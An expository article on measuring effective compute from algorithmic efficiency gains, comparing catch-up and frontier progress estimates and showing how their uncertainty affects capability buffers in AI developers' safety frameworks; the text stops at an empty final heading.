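# Measuring effective compute from algorithmic efficiency gains, and carrying the uncertainty into a capability buffer

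## What effective compute is and why a capability buffer needs it

Effective compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, multiplied by a factor for how well the training methods and data use that arithmetic. A model trained with better techniques therefore counts as if it had used more arithmetic. Researchers use effective compute to track how fast AI improves, and AI companies have used it to decide when a new model needs a fresh round of safety tests. The arithmetic is fairly easy to count, but the factor is harder to estimate, and published ranges for its yearly growth run from under 2× to over 50×.

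### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which the developer adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. A thousand such chips running at that speed for ten weeks would perform about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

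For language models, a shortcut gives an estimate of training compute without information about the hardware. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

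The most direct sign of what this compute achieves is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, so a lower loss is better. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. If that probability rises to one in two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

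A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that links the loss to the size of the run. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a widely used one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss and E is the part of it that no amount of scaling removes. The middle term shrinks as the model grows, and the last term shrinks as the data grow. A, B, α and β are constants estimated by the fit. Multiplying the model size or the data by a given factor always cuts the corresponding term by the same fraction. If α were 0.3, for example, each doubling of the parameters would cut the middle term by 19%. This is why people who study scaling nearly always talk in doublings or factors of ten.

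Almost everyone outside the field cares about what a model can do rather than about its loss. Developers test what a model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. A benchmark score can appear to jump while the loss falls smoothly, for instance because a mathematics test gives credit only for an exactly right answer. This complicates setting a safety margin, because the margin must guard against risk, but the cleanest measurements are at the compute end of the chain.

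### The efficiency multiplier

On a graph of performance against training compute, where each step along the compute axis is a factor of ten, any given set of methods traces a rising curve. If researchers find a better way to filter the training data, the curve moves to the left, because each level of performance now takes less compute. The efficiency multiplier is the size of that shift, measured as how many times more compute the old methods would need to match the new ones. If the new methods get the same result with half the compute, the multiplier is 2.

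A 2026 post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses the same picture to draw out another consequence. At an unchanged budget, the better methods reach a level of performance that the old ones could have reached only with a budget larger by the multiplier. Hence the definition:

effective compute = efficiency multiplier × training compute

Suppose model A was trained with 10^24 FLOP and last year's methods, and model B with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and methods that need half the FLOP for the same result. B's methods give it a multiplier of 2, so its effective compute is 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is four times A's, although B used only twice as many operations. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares this correction to adjusting dollars for inflation. A FLOP achieved more in 2019 than in 2012, so adding up raw FLOP across years is misleading, as adding up unadjusted dollars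 is.

The measure comes from image classification. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, a landmark network of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The paper estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million times in six years, by multiplying a 25-fold efficiency gain up to 2018 by a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs.

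A statement of effective compute needs a baseline and a measure of performance, because a multiplier compares one set of methods with another on that measure. To adapt an example from Heim and Koessler, a complete statement would be "four times the effective compute of GPT-4, judged by test loss". A single multiplier also assumes that the old and new curves are parallel, so that the shift between them is the same at every scale, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports gains that differ with the amount of compute.

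### Halving times, yearly gains and logarithms

Algorithmic progress is the growth of the efficiency multiplier over time. The usual measurements also include gains from better data, so the name is a little misleading. Some researchers express the pace as a yearly gain and others as a halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute needed for a fixed performance to fall by half. A halving time of h months means 12/h halvings a year. Each halving doubles the multiplier, so the yearly gain is a factor of 2^(12/h).

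The published version of the work by Ho and colleagues has a halving time of about 8 months, which is where Epoch AI's often-quoted figure of roughly threefold a year comes from, and a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months. Converted, those three numbers look like this:

| Halving time | Halvings per year | Yearly gain | Gain over six months | Yearly gain as a base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
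| 22 months | 0.55 | 1.5× | 1.2× | 0.16 |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 2.8× | 1.7× | 0.45 |
| 2 months | 6 | 64× | 8× | 1.81 |

Converting months to yearly gains is worth doing every time, because the interval looks much less lopsided in months. Going from 8 months to 22 cuts the yearly gain roughly in half, while going from 8 to 2 multiplies it by about 23. A reader who sees "2 to 22 months" could easily think the slow end is the larger change, since 22 is further from 8.

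The halving time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly gain. A gain of 4× a year is a halving time of 6 months, and 3× a year is about 7½ months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, makes these conversions to show that three estimates in different units nearly agree.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by an efficiency multiplier, so their growth rates multiply too. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute for notable models at about 4× a year since 2010. If the efficiency multiplier also grows by 2.8× a year, effective compute grows by 4 × 2.8, or about 11× a year. Base-10 logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Compute contributes 0.60 and efficiency 0.45, for a total of 1.05, or slightly more than a factor of ten a year. Growth over half a year is half of 1.05 on the log scale,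 which converts back to about 3.35×.

Ho and colleagues rely on the same property in their estimate. Because compute is proportional to parameters times data, the growth rate of effective compute is the growth rate of "effective parameters" plus that of "effective data". If each of these doubles every 16 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

The choice of scale also determines what it means for progress to go twice as fast. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3× in a normal year, for a 9× "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9, or 81×. Doubling 9× to 18× would badly understate the change. On a logarithmic scale, the yearly growth doubles from 0.95 to 1.91 (base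 10).

### What a capability buffer is for

AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon. They set thresholds in advance, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. Careful testing takes weeks of expert work, so companies test only at intervals, and training continues in between. A developer may find in January that its best model is safely below a threshold, and by May have a better model or a much improved version of the same one.

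A capability buffer is the margin between a model's assessed capability and the danger threshold, meant to cover growth until the next assessment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) states that early warning tests should leave an adequate "safety buffer" to account for the gap between rounds of evaluation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) keeps this idea, using "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If the rate of progress makes the buffer inadequate, the company may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds. It needs some estimate of that rate to apply this provision.

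Effective compute is a natural unit for the estimate because it captures both better methods, which a count of FLOP leaves out, and sudden jumps in the size of training runs, which a calendar leaves out. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which the company has since replaced, required a full assessment when a model was at least 4× ahead in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had built up. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect.

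In practice, buffers have been applied less precisely than their stated sizes imply. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a "6x scaling buffer" and a three-month testing interval. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied instead on observation and rough forecasts, which it judged a minimal risk at the time. It also lengthened the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

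Suppose a developer sets a sixfold buffer in effective compute and increases its training compute by 4× a year. With an 8-month halving time, effective compute grows about 11× a year and uses up the buffer in about nine months. With a 22-month halving time, the buffer lasts a year. With a 2-month halving time, it lasts less than four months. That is well before a six-monthly test, by which time effective compute has grown 16×. The halving time is not known well enough to tell whether the buffer is comfortable or far too small, because all three values lie within the interval that Ho and colleagues published.

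Two kinds of error can affect such a calculation. The first, rate error, is error in the assumed yearly growth of the efficiency multiplier. If the developer assumes 2.8× a year and the true rate is 4×, its estimate of effective compute will be too low by a factor of 1.09 after three months, 1.19 after six months and 2 after two years. More frequent testing keeps this error small.

Level error is error in the measured multiplier of one particular model, and testing more often does not reduce it if the measurement stays the same. Model B, for example, used 2 × 10^24 FLOP and has a measured multiplier of 2, so the developer records 4 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. If the danger threshold is 24 × 10^24, the developer believes it has a sixfold buffer. But if the true multiplier is 3, the model is at 6 × 10^24 and the buffer is only fourfold on the day of the test. Errors of that size can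 easily arise. Hernandez and Brown point out that AlexNet was within half a percent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. Stopping there would have reduced the measured gain from 44× to 30×, so the choice of when to end a training run can change the result by a factor of nearly 1.5.

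## Choosing the rate to measure: cheaper old capabilities or a higher frontier

A developer can get a buffer badly wrong even with a good estimate of algorithmic progress, because "algorithmic progress" can mean two different quantities. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the gain in the best capability that a given large compute budget can reach. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates catch-up progress at 16× to 60× a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 6× a year for models at the frontier.

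### Two directions on one diagram

Both quantities appear on the graph of capability against training compute. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) plot capability against dollars instead of FLOP, so that cheaper chips count too. They call the falling cost of a given level of performance the "access effect" and the rising performance from a given budget the "performance effect".

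One number describes both effects if the whole curve moves left by the same factor, but not if only the lower part moves. In the invented example below, the old methods gain 10 points of capability for every tenfold increase in compute, and the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP and scored 50.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old methods | Better methods everywhere (multiplier of 10) | Small models copy the 50-point model |
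|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| 10^24 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 10^25 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

In both of the right-hand columns, a score of 50 now takes 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^25, so catch-up progress is tenfold. With better methods everywhere, the score at the largest budget also rises to 60, which would have taken 10^26 FLOP with the old methods, so frontier progress is tenfold too. With copying, the score at the largest budget stays at 50, so there is no frontier progress. Someone who tracked only the compute needed to score 50 could not tell the two cases apart.

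Unfortunately, the compute needed to reach an old score is much easier to track than frontier progress. Tracking it takes release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how much compute the old methods would have needed to score 60, and nobody trained that model. As Scher points out, if somebody had trained it, the comparison would measure catch-up. The usual workaround is to train smaller models with the old methods and extrapolate.

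Copying is one of several reasons the two rates can differ. A follower knows that a capability is achievable, and often roughly how to achieve it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Several companies had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

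The first model to reach a capability level may also have used more compute than it needed. In Scher's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass one level, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it with far less estimated compute, a difference too large to come from a week of improvement in methods. On the other hand, if extra compute adds less and less capability at the frontier, a modest improvement in methods could be equivalent to a very large increase in compute there. So frontier progress is not necessarily slower than progress in reaching old capabilities with less compute, although distillation is a strong reason to expect it to be.

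### How distillation separates the two rates

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, model called the teacher. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sentence with its last word missing: "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful ...". BERT, a Google language model from 2018, gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and small ones to words such as "future" and "story". The student learns more from each example because the teacher supplies a probability for every word, while a real text would supply only one word. Training reduces −Σ tᵢ log sᵢ, where tᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and sᵢ is the student's. Many developers now train on text written by a stronger model instead of on its probabilities, which is also called distillation.

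DistilBERT, the student in that paper, has 66 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, it scored 77.0 to BERT's 79.5, or 97% of BERT's score. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of BERT's training compute. The 97% matches the GLUE result, but the 3% seems to come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later and much more heavily trained relative of BERT. Sanh and colleagues report that DistilBERT took 8 graphics processors (GPUs) about 90 hours to train, or 720 GPU-hours, which is 2.9% of the 24,576 GPU-hours RoBERTa took (1,024 GPUs for a day). They don't report GPU-hours for BERT itself.

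Turning "97% for 3%" into an efficiency multiplier of 33 would be a mistake, because the two models did not perform equally well. DistilBERT kept only about three-quarters of BERT's lead over ELMo, an older system that scored 68.7 on the same tasks. DistilBERT also started training with half of BERT's layers, and it scored 3.7 points lower when the researchers started it from random weights instead. It therefore benefited from some of BERT's training compute, which a count of DistilBERT's GPU-hours leaves out.

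In the invented example, the teacher took 10^25 FLOP and the student took 10^24, so the student appears to have a multiplier of 10 when the teacher is left out. Adding the teacher's compute brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than training a 50-point model in the ordinary way. If n students share one teacher, the true multiplier is 10n/(n + 10), ignoring the compute used to run the teacher. That is 0.9 for one student, 5 for ten and 9.1 for a hundred.

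Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found the same pattern in experiments on models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training uses the compute better. Distillation is better if the teacher already exists or will serve many students, but only up to an amount of student compute that rises with the student's size.

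That limit is why distillation does so little for the frontier. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that, given enough data or compute, distillation cannot reach a lower loss than ordinary training. Some of their students outperformed their teachers, but beyond some point a better teacher produced a worse student. A company whose largest run is 10^25 FLOP can use distillation to reproduce its existing capabilities with less compute, but using another 10^25 FLOP that way is unlikely to produce a new capability.

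The savings also depend heavily on the skill. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 97.3% for R1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 49.1% against R1's 71.5%. Based on such results, Epoch AI finds that distillation can cut the pre-training compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. Across a broad range of skills, it guesses the saving is several-fold, probably less than tenfold. For safety purposes, the saving on a narrow skill may be the relevant figure, because a dangerous capability can be narrow.

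Researchers disagree about whether to count distilled models. Ho, Denain and colleagues dropped them because they wanted the relation between capability and the compute of the final training run. Scher keeps them, arguing that existing models will by default help to train later ones. Each choice suits the quantity its author wants to measure. An outsider who distils a public model spends no compute on training the teacher, so catch-up progress should ignore that compute, whereas a frontier developer has to train its own teachers. Separating distilled models from the rest is imperfect because companies often do not disclose which models they distilled. Distillation may even have contributed to some leading models. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from the larger GPT-4.5.

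### The falling price of running a model

One widely quoted figure for algorithmic progress, about 3× a year, comes from the cost of using models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices that companies charged per token between April 2024 and October 2025, mostly from archived web pages. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the cost of running the whole test. Including the token count matters for reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but expensive to run because they write so much.

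They then fitted an equation to the costs on each benchmark:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y/(1 − Y)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price falls for a fixed score. In natural logarithms, a β₂ of −1.67 a year means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main fits leave out any model that an earlier model beat on both score and price.

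Prices can fall because sellers cut their margins, so the researchers repeated the fit using only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to host these models, which should keep the price close to the cost of the hardware. To remove the effect of cheaper hardware, the researchers assumed that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year and divided the yearly factor by 1/0.7, or 1.43. On GPQA Diamond, this lowers the factor from 4.6 to 3.2.

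| Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models, open and closed | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| The same, after removing hardware prices | 3.2× (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9) |
| All open-weight models, after removing hardware prices | 0.85× | 1.9× |

The last row removes the best-value filter, and the trend on GPQA Diamond reverses. Open-weight models of equal score became slightly more expensive to run after the hardware correction. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for other things, such as speed. That is plausible, but it means that 3× describes the best-value models and not the typical model. The intervals may also be too narrow, because a model whose price changed several times enters the data several times. The hardware correction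 is a smaller concern. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* takes Epoch AI's hardware trend to be 30% more FLOP per dollar each year, which means dividing by 1.3 and would make the two results 3.5× and 3.6×.

Even a perfect version of this number would be the wrong input for effective compute, because a model's training compute and running cost can move in opposite directions. Take the model from the first section, with 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion training tokens and 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Suppose a model half the size performs equally well after training on 3 trillion tokens. It uses about half the compute per token it writes, but its training took 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so training has become slightly less efficient. The reverse also happens. Scher compares two Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The later one is more capable and took roughly a tenth of the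 training compute, but it costs more to use because its answers are much longer.

This 3× therefore matches the threefold yearly gain that others have estimated for training mostly by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes the fall in running costs mainly to distillation. As the largest models improve, so do the small ones that learn from them, which then reach scores that once required a large model. If that is right, *The Price of Progress* is evidence about catch-up. Its results fit this reading but don't prove it. Prices fell 31× a year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7× for the lowest, and Gundlach and colleagues name distillation as one possible reason.

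### GPT-2 for $73

A well-known example of falling training costs is nanochat, an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that aims to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, as cheaply as possible. According to Karpathy's figures, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000. By January 2026, nanochat scored slightly higher on CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning, after about three hours of training on eight NVIDIA H100 chips, for about $73. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5× a year.

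It is tempting to read this as algorithmic progress of 2.5× a year, but dollars mix several things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a rough split, which is an educated guess and not a measurement:

| Source of the saving | Factor over seven years | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.29× |
| Optimisation (better use of the same hardware) | 2.5× | 1.14× |
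| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 1.26× |
| Better data | 8× | 1.35× |
| All four multiplied | 600× | 2.5× |

Only the last two sources, algorithms and data, belong in an efficiency multiplier that counts FLOP. Cheaper hardware lowers the price of each operation, and optimisation gets more operations out of a chip each hour or makes each one faster. For example, a February 2026 run on nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* switched to an 8-bit number format and changed the model size, which cut the time from 3.04 to 2.91 hours. Algorithms and data together give 5 × 8, or 40×, over the seven years. That is 1.7× a year, so the FLOP needed halves about every 16 months, while the cost in dollars halves every 9 months. A developer that multiplied its growth in FLOP by the full 2.5× annual fall in dollar cost would overstate its effective compute. If it started from its growth in spending on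 chips instead, it could count cheaper hardware twice.

The data factor depends on the test. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat trains on carefully filtered educational text, which helps it answer questions about knowledge and reasoning. Comparing the two on plain text prediction might show a smaller gain.

Reproducing GPT-2 seven years later is catch-up progress, but the rate was only 1.7× a year, far below the 16× to 60× that Scher finds for recent models. Scale may explain part of the gap, because GPT-2 was small and some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. Catch-up rates vary widely with the capability and the period, so a rate from one old model is a poor guide to how fast a new capability will spread.

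### Matching the rate to the risk

Which rate to measure depends on whose model could cross the threshold. Pilz and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of the largest spenders and then spread as the cost of reproducing them falls. A buffer for a developer's own next model therefore has to be based on the rate of frontier progress. Catch-up progress, the rate at which that cost falls, is the one to measure if the buffer covers the time until others can reproduce a dangerous capability.

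Suppose that a developer increases its training compute 4× a year and tests its models every six months. If frontier algorithmic progress is 6× a year, the developer's effective compute grows 24× a year, or 4.9× between tests. Suppose also that it has just found a dangerous capability in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and that a government wants to know when a group with 10^24 FLOP could train an equivalent model. The compute required must fall by a factor of 100, which takes ln 100 / ln g years if it falls by a factor of g each year. The table shows the growth in effective compute between tests and the years until the group could train such a model, for three rates.

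| Assumed yearly efficiency gain | Growth of the developer's effective compute in six months | Time until the group can train an equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 6× (frontier) | 4.9× | 31 months |
| 16× (catch-up, low) | 8× | 20 months |
| 60× (catch-up, high) | 15.5× | 13 months |

If the developer takes 60× from the catch-up literature, it will set a buffer of 15.5× when 4.9× would be enough, and will raise the alarm about models that are still about ten months from the threshold. False alarms are expensive, and repeated ones may make people less willing to act on a real one. A developer can make the same mistake with a single model. If it measures a multiplier of 10 on its small distilled model and applies it to a flagship run of 10^26 FLOP, it will record 10^27 effective FLOP, although distillation may have added nothing at that scale.

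The opposite swap, using the frontier rate in place of the rate for old capabilities, is more dangerous. A government that does this will plan for 31 months of preparation and may get only 20, or 13. Cheaper chips shorten the time further for a group with a fixed dollar budget. If FLOP per dollar also rises 30% a year, the 20 months become 18.

Even the catch-up rate can overstate how long a dangerous capability will take to spread if the calculation starts from the wrong group. Once a well-funded company publishes a model with that capability, everyone else needs only the hardware to run it. That hardware can be modest. Epoch AI found that a gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, though developers may have tuned such small models to the benchmarks. The relevant estimate is therefore how long the best-funded open-weight developer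 would take to catch up. A company with a tenth of the frontier's training compute would take 10 months at 16× a year and under 7 at 60×. The observed lag is shorter. Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capability index, which suggests that the leading open-weight developers either have more than a tenth of the frontier's training compute or catch up faster than these rates imply.

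The developer has some influence over this second clock. Outsiders can distil a model only if they can collect its outputs, so keeping a model inside the company gives them less to copy. They can still rediscover its methods, but they lose the easiest way to catch up. The catch-up rates above come from a period in which companies released most of their best models within months.

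## Estimating the yearly gain by fitting a scaling law to past models

The often-quoted threefold yearly gain comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law that includes publication date to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The fit uses models of many sizes and years that developers had already trained, so it avoids the expense of retraining old methods at a larger scale. Two members of the team had used this approach on image recognition in 2022 and found that the compute needed halved every nine months.

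### Adding the year to the scaling law

The starting point is the scaling law from the first section, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. Ho and colleagues assume that better methods make each parameter and each token worth more every year, at a steady exponential rate:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D (Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date in years, Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of "effective" parameters and data. Putting these into the scaling law gives:

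L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

The new constants are a = α × g_N and b = β × g_D. The fit estimates α, β, a and b, which give the growth rates g_N = a/α and g_D = b/β.

In Ho and colleagues' preferred equation, β is 0.030 and b is 0.038. Each year of progress therefore multiplies the data term by e^(−0.038), a fall of 3.7%. To get the same fall with unchanged methods, a developer would need e^(0.038/0.030), or about 3.5 times, as much data. Extra data lowers the loss so slowly that matching even a small yearly improvement takes a large multiplier. This also makes the result very sensitive to β. With b held at 0.038, raising β from 0.020 to 0.050, the ends of its 90% interval, lowers the yearly gain from 6.7× to 2.1×.

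The time for effective data to double is (β/b) × ln 2, which is 0.55 years, or 6.6 months. The same calculation for parameters uses α = 0.083 and a = −0.001 and gives about minus 58 years, which means practically no change. The two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute, so the doubling times combine like this:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

With these numbers, T_C is also about 6.6 months. The paper reports 6.1 months for this form. The figures differ because the paper's is the median of many refits and the constants above are rounded.

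These values imply that all the progress came from better use of data and none from better use of parameters, but that split is unreliable. The estimates of a and b move in opposite directions when the data change slightly, and according to Epoch AI's newsletter, small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the progress to parameters instead. The combined rate for compute was much more stable.

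The equation also gives only one rate of progress. It shifts the whole curve of loss against compute by the same factor each year, so catch-up progress and frontier progress are equal by construction.

### The data and the choice of equation

Ho and colleagues collected about 400 models, mostly from published papers, and ran their own tests on 25 of them. They measured performance by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The test texts were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both built from Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. The equation needs each model's perplexity, date, parameter count and training dataset size, which they had for 231 models. They left out distilled models, among others, because they expected these to scale differently.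 In the main fit, they used at most three models from any one paper so that a few papers with many similar models would not dominate the result.

To choose an equation, they then tried 15 versions, which differed, for example, in whether progress affected parameters, data or both, and in whether the constants varied between the three test texts. They fitted each version with six strengths of a penalty that discourages large constants, for 90 combinations in total. They compared the combinations using leave-one-out cross-validation. For each combination, they removed one model, fitted the equation to the rest, predicted the removed model's loss, and repeated this for every model.

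Two equations that assumed no algorithmic progress had average squared errors of about 0.057 and 0.063 at their best settings. Most of the equations that included progress had errors between 0.042 and 0.048. The data therefore show fairly clearly that methods improved, but they barely distinguish between accounts of how. Ho and colleagues preferred an equation with an error of about 0.048 to the best-scoring one, whose error was 0.042, because it is simpler and gives a single rate for all three texts. They also tried letting the exponents α and β change over time, which would make the gain depend on scale, but this improved the fit only a little.

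### Why the published intervals differ

Ho and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty. They resampled the models at random, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and refitted the equation. They repeated this 100 times to get a spread of halving times. For the preferred equation, the median is 6.1 months and the 90% interval is 3.3 to 11.3 months.

That interval accounts for uncertainty from which models happened to be in the dataset, but it is calculated assuming the equation is correct. To include uncertainty about the equation, Ho and colleagues pooled the halving times from different versions of it, giving a median of 7.5 months and an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. The first version of their paper, posted in March 2024, reported different numbers.

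| Estimate | Halving time (months) | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| First version, preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| First version, ten best fits pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 2.9× (1.6× to 256×) |
| First version, abstract | 8 (5 to 14) | 2.8× (1.8× to 5.3×) |
| Published version, preferred equation | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 3.9× (2.1× to 12×) |
| Published version, equations pooled | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) | 3.0× (1.4× to 133×) |
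| Published version, abstract | 8 (2 to 22) | 2.8× (1.5× to 64×) |

The intervals are 95% in the first version and 90% in the published one.

The interval in the abstract grew from "5 to 14" months in the first version to "2 to 22" months in the published one, mostly because the researchers reported a different interval, rather than because they became less certain. The first abstract rounded the interval for the preferred equation, and the published one rounded the pooled interval. The pooled interval was already 1.5 to 17.6 months in the first version.

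The team also changed the analysis itself. They rechecked the data and corrected errors, which moved the preferred equation's 95% interval from 4.5–14.3 months to 2.4–14.8 months. They had first pooled the ten best combinations of equation and penalty, which could include the same equation several times. For the published version, they used each equation once, at its best penalty, so that disagreement between equations counted for more. Both sets of numbers are still in circulation, because the summary by Ho and colleagues on Epoch AI's website gives 5–14 months.

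The "1.5× to 64×" that Epoch AI's newsletter now quotes is the interval in the published abstract, converted to yearly gains. The fast end of that interval was 1.7 months before rounding, which is a gain of 133× a year. Rounding it up to 2 months cut the gain by more than half, to 64×.

The newsletter also calls this a 95% interval, whereas the abstract by Ho and colleagues says 90%. The confusion probably comes from the paper, which labels 1.7 to 22.5 months as 95% in the results section but 90% in an appendix. The 90% label is correct, because a footnote gives wider ranges that appear to be the 95% intervals, 2.4 to 14.8 months for the preferred equation and 0.9 to 24.6 for the pooled ones. The first of these nearly matches a table of 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles elsewhere in the paper. The main chart's legend also mistakenly reverses the medians given in the text, attaching 6.1 months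 to the pooled estimate and 7.5 months to the preferred equation.

The fast end of a true 95% interval for the pooled estimates is a doubling time of 0.9 months, or about 10,000× a year. That figure is not a sensible basis for planning, and it shows how unreliable the fast end of such an interval is. Even for the preferred equation, the paper gives the 2.5th percentile as 2.4 months (32× a year) in one place and 2.6 months (25× a year) in another. Only two or three of the 100 refits lie beyond that percentile, so it is poorly determined.

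For a developer that tests every six months, the choice between the two published intervals matters more than the choice between their medians. The median six-month gain is 2.0× for the preferred equation and 1.7× for the pooled ones, but at the fast end of each interval the gains are 3.5× and 11.5×, respectively.

Other reasonable choices also change the median. Allowing for an irreducible loss gives 5.4 months, and accounting for similarities between models from the same paper gives 4.5. How repeated data is counted makes a larger difference. The main fit counts each token in the dataset once, however many times the developer trained on it. Counting every pass gives 3.0 months, or 16× a year. Ho and colleagues reject this because repeated passes help less and less, and some early papers reported 100 to 1,000 of them. Giving later passes less weight is more realistic, but the result then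 depends on how to treat models whose number of passes is unknown. Leaving those models out gives 3.4 months (11.5× a year), and assuming a single pass gives 5.8 months (4.2×).

Ho and colleagues also ran a simpler check without a scaling law. For each of two reference models, Megatron-LM and ALiBi, they looked for later models that matched its perplexity and fitted a line to the falling training compute. The compute needed halved every 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and every 16.6 months for ALiBi, equivalent to efficiency gains of 2.0× and 1.7× a year. Both rates are slower than all the medians above, but each estimate uses only a handful of models and depends on the choice of reference.

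### What a constant rate implies over nine years

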